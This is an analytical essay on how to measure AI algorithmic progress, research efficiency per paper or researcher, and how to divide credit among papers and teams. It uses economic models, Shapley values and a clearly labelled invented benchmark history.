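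The share of progress that comes from better methods is less sensitive than the saving. The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year in total, so the three values of $b$ give shares of roughly 55%, 47% and 73%. Small differences in $k$ affect the saving much more because $k$ divides the exponent. "About half or somewhat more of recent progress came from something other than training compute" is a safer summary of the evidence than "sixfold a year".

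The same calculation works for the invented history, using log-odds as the measure of capability. Suppose C's team had trained larger versions of its system and found that ten times the computing power added 0.60. D gained 0.83 with ten times the computing power, so 0.23 would be due to its method. G gained 0.77 with no increase in computing power, so the whole gain would be due to its method. G's method would be the bigger improvement, equivalent to a 19-fold reduction in the computing power needed, compared with 2.4-fold for D's. If ten times the computing power added only 0.30, G's method would still be the bigger improvement, but the reductions would be about 370-fold for G's and 58-fold for D's.

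### Savings that grow with scale

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computing power at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues dispute this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). According to METR's summary, the biggest savings came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the Transformer and Chinchilla, a 2022 study of how to balance a model's size against the amount of training text.

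In the equation, such an innovation raises $k$, which the calculation above treats as fixed. Suppose an old method has a $k$ of 0.15 and a new one has 0.20, and that both reach the same capability with some small amount of computing power, $F_0$. If a developer trains the new method with $xF_0$, the old one would need $x^{0.20/0.15}F_0$ to match it, so the saving is

$$\frac{x^{4/3}}{x}=x^{1/3}.$$

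The new method saves nothing at $F_0$, a factor of 2.2 at ten times that amount, and a factor of 10 at 1,000 times. A single yearly rate can't describe a saving that changes with scale. Small-scale contests such as the speedrun will also tend to miss methods that help only in large models and reward tricks that work only in small ones.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers Gundlach and colleagues' evidence conclusive. It illustrates the problem with an extreme case, in which capability depends on the quality of algorithms $A$ and on training computing power $T$:

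$$C=\min(A,T)\cdot T.$$

If $A$ and $T$ both start at 100, capability is 10,000. Raising $A$ to 1,000 changes nothing, because there isn't enough computing power to use the better algorithms. Raising $T$ to 1,000 multiplies capability by ten, and raising both multiplies it by 100. There is no single way to divide this 100-fold gain between the two, because better algorithms contribute nothing if they come first and a factor of ten if they come second.

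Real AI development is probably less extreme than that. The paper also suggests that algorithms may have favoured large scales because developers expected more computing power and looked for methods that would use it. If so, researchers with a fixed budget might find methods better suited to that budget, and past savings would be a poor guide to what they could achieve.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed equal savings at every scale because they lacked the data to test that assumption. Their sixfold figure is best read as an average for leading models over a period when training budgets were also growing quickly.

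### Google DeepMind's explanation

The distinction mattered in October 2026, when a Google DeepMind model scored above the trend. The company credited more computing power and organisational investment, not faster research. More computing power means a larger $F$ in the equation, so the score could have risen above the trend while $b$ stayed on its old path. To check this, outsiders would need to know how much computing power was used in training and have a value of $k$ that holds at that scale.

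Organisational investment is harder to classify. If a company hires more researchers or gives them more computing power for experiments, it may find better methods sooner, and $b$ will rise faster even if each researcher is no more productive than before. Algorithmic progress would then speed up without any gain in research efficiency.

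## Progress per paper and per researcher

A field may progress faster simply because more people work in it. Research efficiency adjusts for this by dividing progress by effort. Researchers can measure progress in records, percentage points, log-odds, capability units or savings in computing power, and effort in papers, authors, employees, money or experiments. Whether efficiency seems to have risen or fallen can depend on the units they choose.

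### One history, several answers

On the invented benchmark, the record rose from 62.0% to 80.6% over four papers (B to E), then to 93.4% over the next five (F to J). B, F and J set no records but still count as research effort.

| Progress per paper | B to E | F to J | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New records | 0.75 | 0.60 | −20% |
| Percentage points | 4.65 | 2.56 | −45% |
| Log-odds | 0.23 | 0.25 | +5% |
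| Log-odds, without the effect of extra computing power | 0.08 | 0.25 | nearly triples |

Measured in percentage points, efficiency fell by 45%. Measured in log-odds, which match capability units when there is only one benchmark, it didn't fall. The last row assumes, as before, that D's team used ten times as much computing power as C's and that this alone added 0.60. It also assumes that no other team changed its computing power. Under these assumptions, the average paper from B to E cut the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 1.4, and the average paper from F to J cut it by a factor of 2.6.

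The fall in points per paper was partly unavoidable. After E, the record was 16.4 points below the ceiling of 97%, so five papers could gain an average of at most 3.3 points each. Even if they had reached the ceiling, they would have gained 29% fewer points per paper than B to E. Records per paper is no better a measure, because records become rarer with each attempt even if every system is equally good.

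The measure of effort matters just as much. If papers B to E had three authors each and F to J had six, progress per author, in log-odds, would have fallen by almost half. Progress per year fell by about a quarter because papers came out less often after June 2020, though each paper contributed about as much as before.

The date dividing the two periods can matter more than any of this. If the second period starts with D instead of F, log-odds gained per paper rise ninefold. If it starts with E, they fall by 30%. Two large jumps account for most of the progress in this history, so comparing two periods mostly shows which period contains the jumps. The difference between 0.23 and 0.25 is therefore not evidence of rising efficiency.

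### Growth per effective researcher

Economists have a standard version of this ratio. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as

$$\frac{\dot{A}/A}{S},$$

where $A$ is a measure of technology, $\dot{A}/A$ is its proportional growth per year, and $S$ is the effective number of researchers.

They calculate $S$ by dividing research spending by the average income of highly educated workers. If that average is $100,000, a laboratory that spends $20 million on 200 staff and $200 million on computing power has 2,200 effective researchers. This method also allows for differences in talent, since less able recruits should earn less and so add less to the total.

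Their best-known example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, which is steady growth of about 35% a year. Between 1971 and 2014, the effective number of researchers working on it rose 18-fold, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41.

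The size of the fall depends on which research is counted. With a narrow definition of chip research, productivity fell by a factor of 8, and with a broad one by a factor of 26. With Intel's research alone, it fell by a factor of 347, because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. Dividing AI progress by the staff of one fast-growing company would exaggerate the fall in research productivity in the same way.

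The result also depends on measuring progress as a growth rate. To keep the same growth rate, a chip with twice as many transistors must gain twice as many the next year. If we count transistors added per researcher instead, productivity rose more than 100,000-fold over the same period. An essay for the OECD makes the same point about farming. A constant amount of research produced constant yearly increases in crop yields, but the growth rate fell from 1.5% to 1.0% because yields had risen.

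Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that a more accurate title would be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" That is a reasonable question about an economy, because economic growth is normally exponential. But a benchmark score can't exceed 100%, so there is no similar reason to expect it to grow exponentially. On the invented benchmark, accuracy grows by 6.6% per paper from B to E and 2.9% from F to J, so Bloom's ratio falls by 55%. If $A$ is instead the odds of a right answer, its growth is the gain in log-odds, and the ratio rises by 5%.

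### Harder problems and duplicated work

Even with a suitable scale, there are at least two explanations for a falling ratio. One is that the remaining problems are harder. The other is that more researchers are duplicating each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a formula that includes both:

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=\alpha S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Dividing by $S$ gives research productivity:

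$$\frac{\dot{A}/A}{S}=\alpha S^{\lambda-1}A^{-\beta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, adding researchers reduces productivity immediately. With $\lambda=0.75$, for example, doubling the number of researchers makes technology grow 68% faster, so each researcher contributes 16% less. If $\beta$ is above 0, productivity falls as technology improves, even if that number stays the same.

These effects are hard to separate because technology and research effort usually grow together. When both grow steadily, the formula gives

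$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A}=\frac{\lambda g_S}{\beta},$$

where $g_S$ is the growth rate of effort. The data then determine only the ratio $\lambda/\beta$. For Moore's law, it is about 35% divided by 6.8%, or 5. A $\lambda$ of 1 with a $\beta$ of 0.19 fits these figures exactly as well as a $\lambda$ of 0.75 with a $\beta$ of 0.15.

A sudden change in effort would be more informative. If half of a field's researchers left, the rest would duplicate less of each other's work, but the remaining problems would be just as hard.

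Bloom and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 in their main results, so they don't correct for duplication. With $\lambda=0.75$, the 18-fold increase in effort on Moore's law would count as about ninefold. Duplication on that scale would explain some, but not most, of the fall in productivity, at least in growth-rate terms.

Another approach is to look for signs that problems are getting harder without relying on a scale of progress. Economists use "burden of knowledge" for the amount someone has to learn before they can contribute anything new. Benjamin Jones found that inventors' age at first patent was rising and that research teams were growing, both of which suggest a heavier burden. *Are new ideas in AI getting harder to find?* reports what it calls decent evidence of a growing burden in AI too. This evidence supports the explanation that problems are getting harder, but it can't show how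 much of a fall in efficiency the burden caused.

### Counting authors in computer vision

Tamay Besiroglu applied the economists' approach to AI in *Are Models Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to the innovation newsletter What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu measured effort by counting the different people who published on a topic, and progress by benchmark results, including 56 measures for computer vision. The number of authors grew, but progress did not visibly speed up, so progress per author fell.

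One problem is that these authors weren't all working on the same benchmarks. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 researchers and ten benchmarks to 10,000 researchers and 100 benchmarks. If each benchmark progresses as fast as before, dividing one benchmark's progress by the whole field's headcount would show a 90% fall in efficiency, even though there are still 100 researchers per benchmark.

Economists raised the same objection to figures for the whole economy, where the number of products grows along with the number of researchers. Bloom and colleagues responded by studying individual products, and still found falling research productivity. The equivalent for AI would be to count only the people who worked on each benchmark, but that would be too narrow because methods spread between tasks. For example, a better way of training translation networks can also raise scores on image tests, and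 the work of developing it doesn't appear in the result histories of those tests.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes this problem in more recent estimates. Paper counts for one field leave out work in other fields, and figures for a company's staff and computing power leave out the academic research it uses. The post concerns $r$, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from the formula above. An $r$ above 1 means that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. The estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and language models all give a substantial probability that $r$ is above 1, but they are too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

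*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares methods ranging from simple calculations to Bayesian inference and applies them to cases that include software research. The methods suit different amounts of data, but none can recover unrecorded research effort.

Besiroglu found in 2020 that more research effort had not accelerated progress. Progress on several combined measures of AI ability has sped up since then, so a study today couldn't start from that finding. The speedup alone doesn't show that efficiency has risen, because effort has grown as well.

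### People and computing power in one equation

In a later study, *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) examined how much a project's progress depended on its researchers and how much on its computing power. They used results from individual papers, covering 151 models from 2012 to 2021 with results on ImageNet or on MS COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs.

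They measured progress as the gain in log-odds over a baseline, the median score of the models that papers at the time used for comparison. With the median, a team can't improve its result by choosing a weak model for comparison. The median wouldn't help if the whole field used weak baselines, which Armstrong and colleagues found was the case in information retrieval.

They measured a team's "human capital" with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers. The network compressed information such as the authors' earlier publications, citations and grants into one number, then used it to predict how many citations each paper would get and how prestigious its journal or conference would be. The number predicted these outcomes four to five times as well as common measures such as earlier citations. But citations also reflect fame, so a well-known team may get a higher value than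 an equally skilled unknown one.

In simplified form, their equation is

$$g=mS^{a}C^{b},$$

where $g$ is the gain, $S$ is the team's human capital, $C$ is its computing power, and $m$ is the same for all papers on a task in a given year.

| Task | Results | Researchers ($a$) | Computing power ($b$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 96 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Object detection | 40 | 0.32–0.35 | 0.25 |
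| Both together | 136 | 0.28–0.30 | 0.15–0.18 |

Using the lower estimates for both tasks together, doubling computing power is associated with an 11% larger gain and doubling human capital with a 21% larger one. Doubling both makes the gain only 34% larger, so progress per unit of input falls by a third. Large projects would therefore look less efficient than small ones, even if they were the only way to reach the highest scores. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that human capital has no natural unit, so doubling it isn't quite the same as doubling a team's headcount.

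They also calculate that a research group should spend a share $b/(a+b)$ of its budget, between 29% and 44%, on computing power. In most US science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20% of research spending. An efficiency figure based only on the number of people will therefore miss a large part of the effort in AI.

The estimates changed little when the researchers removed a few results or grouped papers into periods of six or 18 months instead of a year. The data cover only published models, which is a larger concern. The equation also uses the logarithm of each gain, so it can't include a model that failed to beat the baseline. If larger teams can tolerate more failures, their true gain per unit of effort is lower than estimated.

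The study also assumes that researchers can all build on each other's ideas soon after they are discovered. That was reasonable for computer vision in the 2010s, when even secretive companies published much of their AI research. It would be a poor assumption for leading language models now.

### A production model for the whole field

Douglas and Verstyuk, who built the Aggregate State of the Art index, tried to explain the output of the whole field with one equation:

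$$Y=AK^{0.2}L^{0.8}.$$

Here $K$ is computing power, $L$ is the number of researchers, $Y$ is the field's output and $A$ is research productivity, not the level of technology. The exponents come from US accounts for 2017, in which research and development companies spent about 80% of the value they produced on staff. In economic theory, each input's share of the value produced equals its exponent if markets are competitive.

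This explains how fast growth in computing power can produce much slower growth in research. If computing power doubles every two years, it grows 32-fold in ten, which alone doubles research output, since $32^{0.2}=2$. Papers and patents on AI have doubled about every ten years. The match is impressive because Douglas and Verstyuk fitted only the height of each curve and took the exponents from separate data.

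Benchmark indices fit the model much less well because they double every two and a half to three years. With computing power doubling every two years, the workforce would also have to double about every three years to match that growth. Otherwise $A$, which has no trend in the model, would have to grow by roughly 16% to 21% a year.

Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that computing power for AI grew faster than their data show. They had no direct measure of it, so they used total US computing power and assumed that AI's share was constant. Their own evidence contradicts that assumption. The revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

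But a sixfold increase in AI's share would raise output by a factor of only $6^{0.2}$, or 1.4. At its usual rate, the index would grow 16- to 28-fold over those 12 years. The model gives about 2.3-fold growth with a constant share and 3.3-fold with the increase, so most of the gap remains.

The model fits the index much better if all computing power for AI research grew as fast as the computing power used to train the most notable models, which doubled every six months between 2010 and 2022. The predicted output would then double every two and a half years, as the index does. However, the largest training runs can grow faster than the total if developers concentrate their resources on fewer, larger models. The match therefore depends on a growth rate that nobody has measured.

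The labour data have similar problems. They cover everyone in the United States who works as a computer systems analyst or computer scientist, most of whom presumably don't do AI research. If the share who do AI research rose, $L$ understates the growth in effort. The labour data also cover only the United States, while the benchmark results come from all over the world, so growth in Chinese research would raise the output without changing the measured labour.

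The 14 yearly values of the index are also too few to test the model well, especially since both the index and the model's prediction rise over time. Many other equations would fit about as well, so the model's $R^2$ of 0.73 for the index is weak evidence that 0.2 and 0.8 are the right exponents. Besiroglu and colleagues' results suggest a larger role for computing power in AI.

The two growth rates also show how much the choice of scale affects measured efficiency. If both held over the same decade, the number of papers would double while the index grew 10- to 16-fold. The index would then gain five to eight times as much per paper at the end of the decade as at the start. Efficiency by Bloom's ratio would halve, because the index's growth rate would stay the same while the number of papers doubled.

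### Papers as a unit in 2026

Douglas and Verstyuk treat papers as something researchers produce, whereas a figure for progress per paper treats them as effort. The two uses are linked:

$$\frac{\text{progress}}{\text{researcher}}=\frac{\text{progress}}{\text{paper}}\times\frac{\text{papers}}{\text{researcher}}.$$

If AI helps researchers write twice as many papers without speeding up progress, progress per paper halves and progress per researcher stays the same. As *Generative AI and the future of scientometrics* (2025) points out, paper counts measure productivity only if the relationship between effort and output is fairly stable.

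It probably isn't stable now. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The previous doubling took about eight years. Avasthi (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. If AI had progressed at a constant speed, progress per submission in that category would have fallen by more than 80%.

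AI tools explain some of this growth, though it's unclear how much. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which signs of AI use were associated with 36% more preprints a month on arXiv. That is well short of a doubling, and some of the difference may be due to more productive researchers adopting AI sooner. Newer tools might have a larger effect.

On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, with no more than three under consideration at once. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. Gault (2026) reports that moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope", more studies split across several papers, and more dense papers written by AI. A small proportion of authors submitted many of the low-quality papers.

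Rejected papers count towards the limit. Avasthi objects that the flow of research into the archive now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people do. Anyone measuring efficiency may therefore be unable to compare paper counts from before and after the cap. The cap hasn't reduced the total so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October.

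Leading companies create the opposite problem, because they can set records without publishing a paper. Suppose G's system had come from a company that only announced its score. F to J would then include four papers instead of five, and their efficiency would rise from 0.25 to 0.31 log-odds per paper. If G's team had instead split its work into three papers, the total would be seven and efficiency would fall to 0.18. The research and the record curve would be the same in both cases.

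### Counting people when AI does some of the work

Counting authors avoids some of these problems but adds others. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) divided the credit for each paper equally among its authors and found that the average author's yearly total fell by about 10% between 2000 and 2020. Authors may be doing less, papers may need more work, or more papers may list people who contributed little. If one of four authors did nothing, counting all four overstates the number of people who did the work by a third.

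Staff numbers, when companies release them, measure research effort better than author lists do, but they leave out work by AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites a report that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, and the paper calls the evidence weak. Still, a team of 100 engineers with AI agents can put in more effort than the same 100 could alone.

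The paper models this extra labour as $C^{\gamma}K$, where $C$ is the AI's capability, $K$ is the computing power available to run it, and $\gamma$ measures how much capability matters compared with the number of AI workers. Nobody knows $\gamma$ well, so researchers can't yet reliably convert AI work into an equivalent number of people.

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on some tasks is therefore not an estimate of research efficiency. If the company's staff had stayed the same size, progress per employee would have doubled, but progress per dollar would be unchanged if its spending on staff and computing power had doubled too.

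Total research spending is probably the best measure of effort for leading companies now. It covers salaries, experiments and the cost of running AI agents, and it includes failed projects. The main difficulty is that companies rarely separate research from other spending. Comparisons over time are also harder because a dollar buys more computing power each year.

### What an efficiency figure has to state

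METR's estimate for the NanoGPT speedrun, roughly $2,500 of human work for each 1% gain in speed, is easy to interpret because it gives units for both effort and progress. Most figures need more detail. Readers need to know what scale progress is measured on, whose effort counts, and whether that effort includes failures, unpublished work and research borrowed from other fields. They also need to know the dates covered and how the result changes with different dates, since a single large jump can reverse the trend. Finally, they need to know whether extra computing power is counted as effort, subtracted from progress, or neither, because doing both would penalise a team twice for the same resource.

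A usable statement for the invented benchmark would be: "From June 2020 to December 2022, the record rose by 0.25 log-odds per published paper, calculated from scores on a scale from 0 to 100%. This figure counts five papers, excludes unpublished attempts, and is not adjusted for computing power. Starting one paper earlier, with E, lowers it to 0.21."

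## Dividing credit among papers and teams

An efficiency figure compares a field's total progress with its total effort, but funders and employers often want to know how much of that progress each paper or team produced. The simplest rule gives all the credit to the current record holder. Paper I holds the record on the invented benchmark, so it would get credit for the whole rise from 62.0% to 93.4%, although its system answered only four more questions correctly than paper H's. Papers D and G produced most of the rise but would get no credit.

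### Four algorithms and three problems

Record holders are also a poor guide when different systems are good at different problems. *Quantifying Algorithmic Improvements over Time* (Kotthoff, Fréchette and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with four algorithms and three problems.

| Algorithm | Problems solved | Year | Stand-alone score | Marginal contribution | Shapley value | Temporal Shapley value |
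|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first and second | 2016 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | first | 2015 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | second | 2015 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | third | 2017 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The stand-alone score is the number of problems an algorithm solves. It ranks algorithm 1 first but doesn't reflect that only algorithm 4 can solve the third problem. Fréchette, Kotthoff and colleagues (2016), in *Using the Shapley Value to Analyze Algorithm Portfolios*, add that stand-alone scores reward near-clones. A copy of algorithm 1 with trivial changes would also score 2.

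An algorithm's marginal contribution is what the whole collection would lose without it. Without algorithm 4, the third problem would go unsolved, so algorithm 4 gets 1. Removing any one of algorithms 1, 2 and 3 would still leave the first two problems solved, so each of them gets zero. That seems wrong, because those two problems would go unsolved without at least some of them.

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a joint gain in game theory. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) mentions that people also use it to divide an airport's costs among its users. Rahwan and Michalak (2013) proposed it for collections of algorithms. Imagine that the algorithms join the collection one at a time, and that each gets credit for the problems that no earlier member could solve. The Shapley value is an algorithm's average credit over all possible joining orders:

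$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi}\big[v(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi)\big].$$

Here $n$ is the number of algorithms, $\pi$ is a joining order, $B_\pi$ is the set of algorithms that join before $i$ in that order, and $v$ is the number of problems that at least one member of a set can solve.

The example has 24 joining orders, but the values can be worked out one problem at a time. Algorithms 1 and 2 both solve the first problem and are equally likely to join first, so each gets half a point for it. Algorithms 1 and 3 split the second problem in the same way, and algorithm 4 gets the whole point for the third. The four values add up to 3, the number of problems solved. The stand-alone scores add up to 5 because they count some problems twice, while the marginal contributions add up to only 1.

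### Credit that respects dates

The Shapley value ignores publication dates. Algorithms 2 and 3 came out in 2015 and together solved the first two problems. Algorithm 1 came out a year later and solved no new problems, yet it gets as much credit as algorithm 4, the first to solve the third problem.

Kotthoff and colleagues therefore introduced the temporal Shapley value. It uses the same calculation but averages only over the set $\Pi_T$ of joining orders in which older algorithms come before newer ones:

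$$\phi_i^{T}=\frac{1}{|\Pi_T|}\sum_{\pi\in\Pi_T}\big[v(B_\pi\cup\{i\})-v(B_\pi)\big].$$

Algorithms from the same period can join in any order. In the example, only two orders remain: 2, 3, 1, 4 and 3, 2, 1, 4. In both, algorithm 1 adds nothing and each of the others adds one problem.

A record curve would divide the credit in almost the opposite way. Algorithm 1 solved no new problem, but it would get a jump for raising the best stand-alone score from one problem to two in 2016. Algorithm 4 would get no jump for the new problem it solved, because it never held the record.

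Kotthoff and colleagues prove that their rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

- The shares add up to the total value.
- An entry that never adds anything gets nothing.
- Entries from the same period get equal treatment.
- The credit for two tests together is the sum of the credit for each.

The ordinary Shapley value meets a similar set of conditions but treats all entries equally, whatever their dates. The proof's conditions already give priority by date, so the proof doesn't establish that the first algorithm to solve a problem deserves all the credit.

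How to divide credit between an old algorithm and a new one depends on the purpose. Researchers often make a new algorithm by improving an old one. Under the ordinary Shapley value, the old and new versions each get roughly half of what either would get if the other didn't exist, and the new one gets slightly more. Kotthoff and colleagues consider this reasonable for judging how useful each version is now, but a strange way to give credit for ideas. That seems right, so someone choosing a program to run should use a different measure from someone awarding a prize.

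### Results for SAT solvers and quicksort

Kotthoff and colleagues tried the measure on SAT solvers, which are programs that check whether a logical formula can be made true. They took solvers and problems from five competitions between 2007 and 2014 and allowed each run 5,000 seconds of processor time. A solver got about one point for each problem it solved, with a tiny bonus for speed. To value a group of solvers, they took the highest score any member got on each problem and added up those scores.

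The two measures ranked the 38 solvers very differently on the 1,203 randomly generated problems. The ordinary Shapley value placed solvers from 2014 in the top nine spots, with dimetheus first. Dimetheus fell to ninth under the temporal version, and six of the top eight solvers dated from 2007. Two of those, March-KS and KCNFS, rose from 27th and 28th to seventh and eighth. Kotthoff and colleagues explain that much of dimetheus's advantage over most solvers was on problems that some of the strongest early solvers could also solve.

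The early solvers rise partly because of where the data begin. The 2007 solvers have no predecessors in the data, so they get the credit for every problem that older programs could already solve. Such programs did exist, since Kotthoff and colleagues mention solvers from 1997 and 2005 in another example. If we leave the 2007 solvers out of the ranking but still treat their problems as solved, dimetheus ranks third, which reflects its contribution more fairly.

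The same problem affects their study of the MiniZinc challenge, a contest for programs that solve scheduling and similar puzzles. They could run only the solvers from 2014 to 2016, although the contest began in 2008. Most of the top solvers by temporal Shapley value came from 2014, the first year in the data. LCG-Glucose, a 2016 entry, ranked first by ordinary Shapley value but 13th by temporal Shapley value.

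Quicksort gives a more extreme result. It sorts a list by picking one element, the pivot, moving smaller elements to one side and larger ones to the other, and then repeating the process on each side. Kotthoff and colleagues compared insertion sort, an older method, with eight versions of quicksort that differ in how they choose the pivot. The newest version, from 2009, uses two pivots and is part of the programming language Java.

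This dual-pivot version ranked first by the ordinary Shapley value, but by the temporal value it got about one part in 8,000 of the credit, while two versions from 1961 shared 99.9%. Kotthoff and colleagues still call it a major improvement because it got more credit than any single version from 1978 or 1993, but that description is generous for so small a share.

The division of credit depends partly on the unit of measurement. The scores depend on running time, and replacing insertion sort with quicksort saved a huge amount of it on long lists. A later version that cut the remaining time by a tenth would save very little by comparison. Later versions would get a larger share of the credit on a logarithmic scale, just as gains near the top of a benchmark count for more in log-odds than in percentage points.

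### When the share is simply the jump

Most benchmark histories contain only total scores, so the natural value for a group of papers is the best score among them:

$$v(S)=\max_{j\in S}s_j.$$

If each paper has its own period, only one joining order respects the dates. Paper $k$ joins after papers 1 to $k-1$, when the best score is $R_{k-1}$, and afterwards the best score is $R_k$. Its temporal Shapley value is therefore

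$$v(\{1,\dots,k\})-v(\{1,\dots,k-1\})=R_k-R_{k-1}.$$

A paper that sets a record gets credit equal to its jump over the previous record, and any other paper gets zero. *SPRM* (2026) uses a similar method to credit the steps in a chain of reasoning. It notes the same simplification, that when only one order is possible, the Shapley average becomes the value each step adds to the steps before it.

Crediting each paper with its jump on the record curve therefore gives the same result as the temporal Shapley value. This supports using jumps to divide credit, but it also means the more elaborate method adds nothing unless several papers share a period or there is data beyond total scores.

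The table divides the 31.4-point rise on the invented benchmark in three ways. It measures value from A's score of 62.0%, so A and B get no credit.

| Paper | Shapley value | Temporal, one paper per period | Temporal, calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 2.6 | 16.5 | 5.6 |
| E | 2.7 | 0.6 | 6.2 |
| F | 2.5 | 0 | 5.3 |
| G | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| H | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| I | 6.3 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
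| J | 6.1 | 0 | 1.1 |

The ordinary Shapley value divides each part of the score range equally among all the papers that scored at least that high. For example, four papers scored at least 90.0%, so each gets a quarter of the 9.4 points between E's score and G's. Ranking papers by credit therefore always gives the same order as ranking them by score. J never held the record but gets more than twice as much credit as D, because it came out late enough to use everyone else's work.

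### How wide a period should be

The last column treats papers from the same calendar year as simultaneous. As a result, D loses about two thirds of its credit to E and F, which had similar scores later in 2020, and G becomes the most important paper.

The wide periods seem unfair to D here, because F came out nine months later and its team had plenty of time to read D's paper and copy the method. But very narrow periods can be unfair too. If an independent team had published the same 80.0% a week after D, it would get no credit, even though it couldn't have copied anything in a week. A sensible period is roughly as long as a competent team needs to adopt a published idea, which differs between fields.

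Wide periods make credit less sensitive to how papers are dated. If D were dated by its conference instead of its preprint, E would get all of D's credit under the one-paper rule, but credit would not change with calendar years.

The quicksort result depends on the period in the same way. One of the two 1961 versions uses the first element of the list as the pivot and got 49% of the credit, while the other uses a random element and got 51%. We can calculate from the values Kotthoff and colleagues published how this split would change if one version were a day older. If the first-element version were older, it would get 98% of the credit and the random version less than 2%. If the random version were older, it would get 99.9% and the first-element version almost nothing. The finding that the random pivot "improved the most" is therefore only as reliable as the decision to treat the two versions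 as simultaneous.

### Results on single questions

Total scores can't show whether a paper solved something new. E answered 806 questions correctly and F answered 795. F might have solved none of the 194 questions that E missed, or all of them. Credit based on results for each question could give F anything from zero to 19.4 points, while the record curve gives it zero in every case.

Question-level credit can reward guessing on multiple-choice tests. A system that guesses on all 194 of those questions, with four options each, will get about 48 right. If nobody had answered those 48 correctly before, it will earn almost five points of credit for luck, and each new system that guesses will earn some more. SAT solvers mostly avoid this problem because another program can check a proposed solution. On a test where systems can guess, it would be better to give credit only for questions that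 a system answers correctly in several repeated runs.

The formula's value for a group assumes that someone always picks the right member. This is reasonable for SAT solvers running side by side, because a user can stop as soon as one of them finds a solution. But if ten language models give different answers to a history question, the user doesn't know which one to believe, so the group's value can be far higher than any score it could achieve.

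### Borrowed ideas

A more basic problem is that these measures divide credit for results, while people usually want to know who to credit for ideas. Suppose D's team took paper B's method and trained it with ten times as much computing power. B gets nothing under the one-paper rule because it scored only 61.0%, and D gets 16.5 points. If the method came from a paper on another benchmark, the calculation leaves that paper out. Such borrowing is common, and METR found that imported ideas accounted for a little over half of the proportional gain in the NanoGPT speedrun.

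Kotthoff presented the method at a 2019 workshop at Stanford University. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) reports that he distinguished research that generates new ideas from research that presents complementary approaches. The temporal Shapley value alone can't separate the two, because Algorithm 4 gets one point whether it introduced a new principle or applied a well-known one to a neglected type of problem. The workshop's participants also agreed that marginal improvements are often important contributions, which is another reason not to treat a small share as a sign of unimportant work.

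One possible correction is to pass part of each paper's credit back to the papers it built on. Someone would have to decide which papers those were and how much credit to pass back. If D passed half of its credit to B, B would get 8.25 points, and if D passed a tenth, B would get 1.65. The result history contains no evidence for choosing one fraction over the other.

### From papers to teams

Shares that add up to the total are convenient for comparing teams, because a team's credit is the sum of its papers' shares. Suppose a company produced papers D, E, H and I, and a university produced C and G. The table compares the two teams using jumps. The last row again subtracts the 0.60 log-odds assumed to come from D's extra computing power.

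| Measure | Company | University | Company's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records after A | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Percentage points | 20.5 | 10.9 | 65% |
| Log-odds | 1.32 | 0.84 | 61% |
| Log-odds, without the effect of extra computing power | 0.72 | 0.84 | 46% |

The company leads on the first three measures and falls behind on the fourth. The first three correctly show who raised the record, since the company did produce the better systems. The fourth comes closer to showing who found the better methods.

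The best-known study of the teams behind benchmark records is by Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2021). They looked for links between researchers and institutions that go beyond co-authorship, and called the resulting groups communities. This is useful because two laboratories can depend on each other's work without ever writing a paper together.

Hybrid, multi-institution and persevering communities were more likely to improve the record. The European Commission describes the hybrid ones as including both universities and companies, and adds that a community was more likely to beat the record if it included a technology giant such as Google, Microsoft or Facebook. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues caution that the results don't extend beyond the popular benchmarks they selected.

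### More attempts and more computing power

It is tempting to conclude that universities and companies should work together more. But a community can be more likely to set a record simply because it tries more often. Suppose that every submission has a 20% chance of setting a record, whoever makes it. A community with two submissions has a

$$1-0.8^2=36\%$$

chance of at least one record, and a community with ten has an 89% chance. Communities that span several institutions will usually have more people and so more submissions, and those that persevere have more almost by definition. A fairer comparison would use records per submission, and ideally count the attempts that nobody published.

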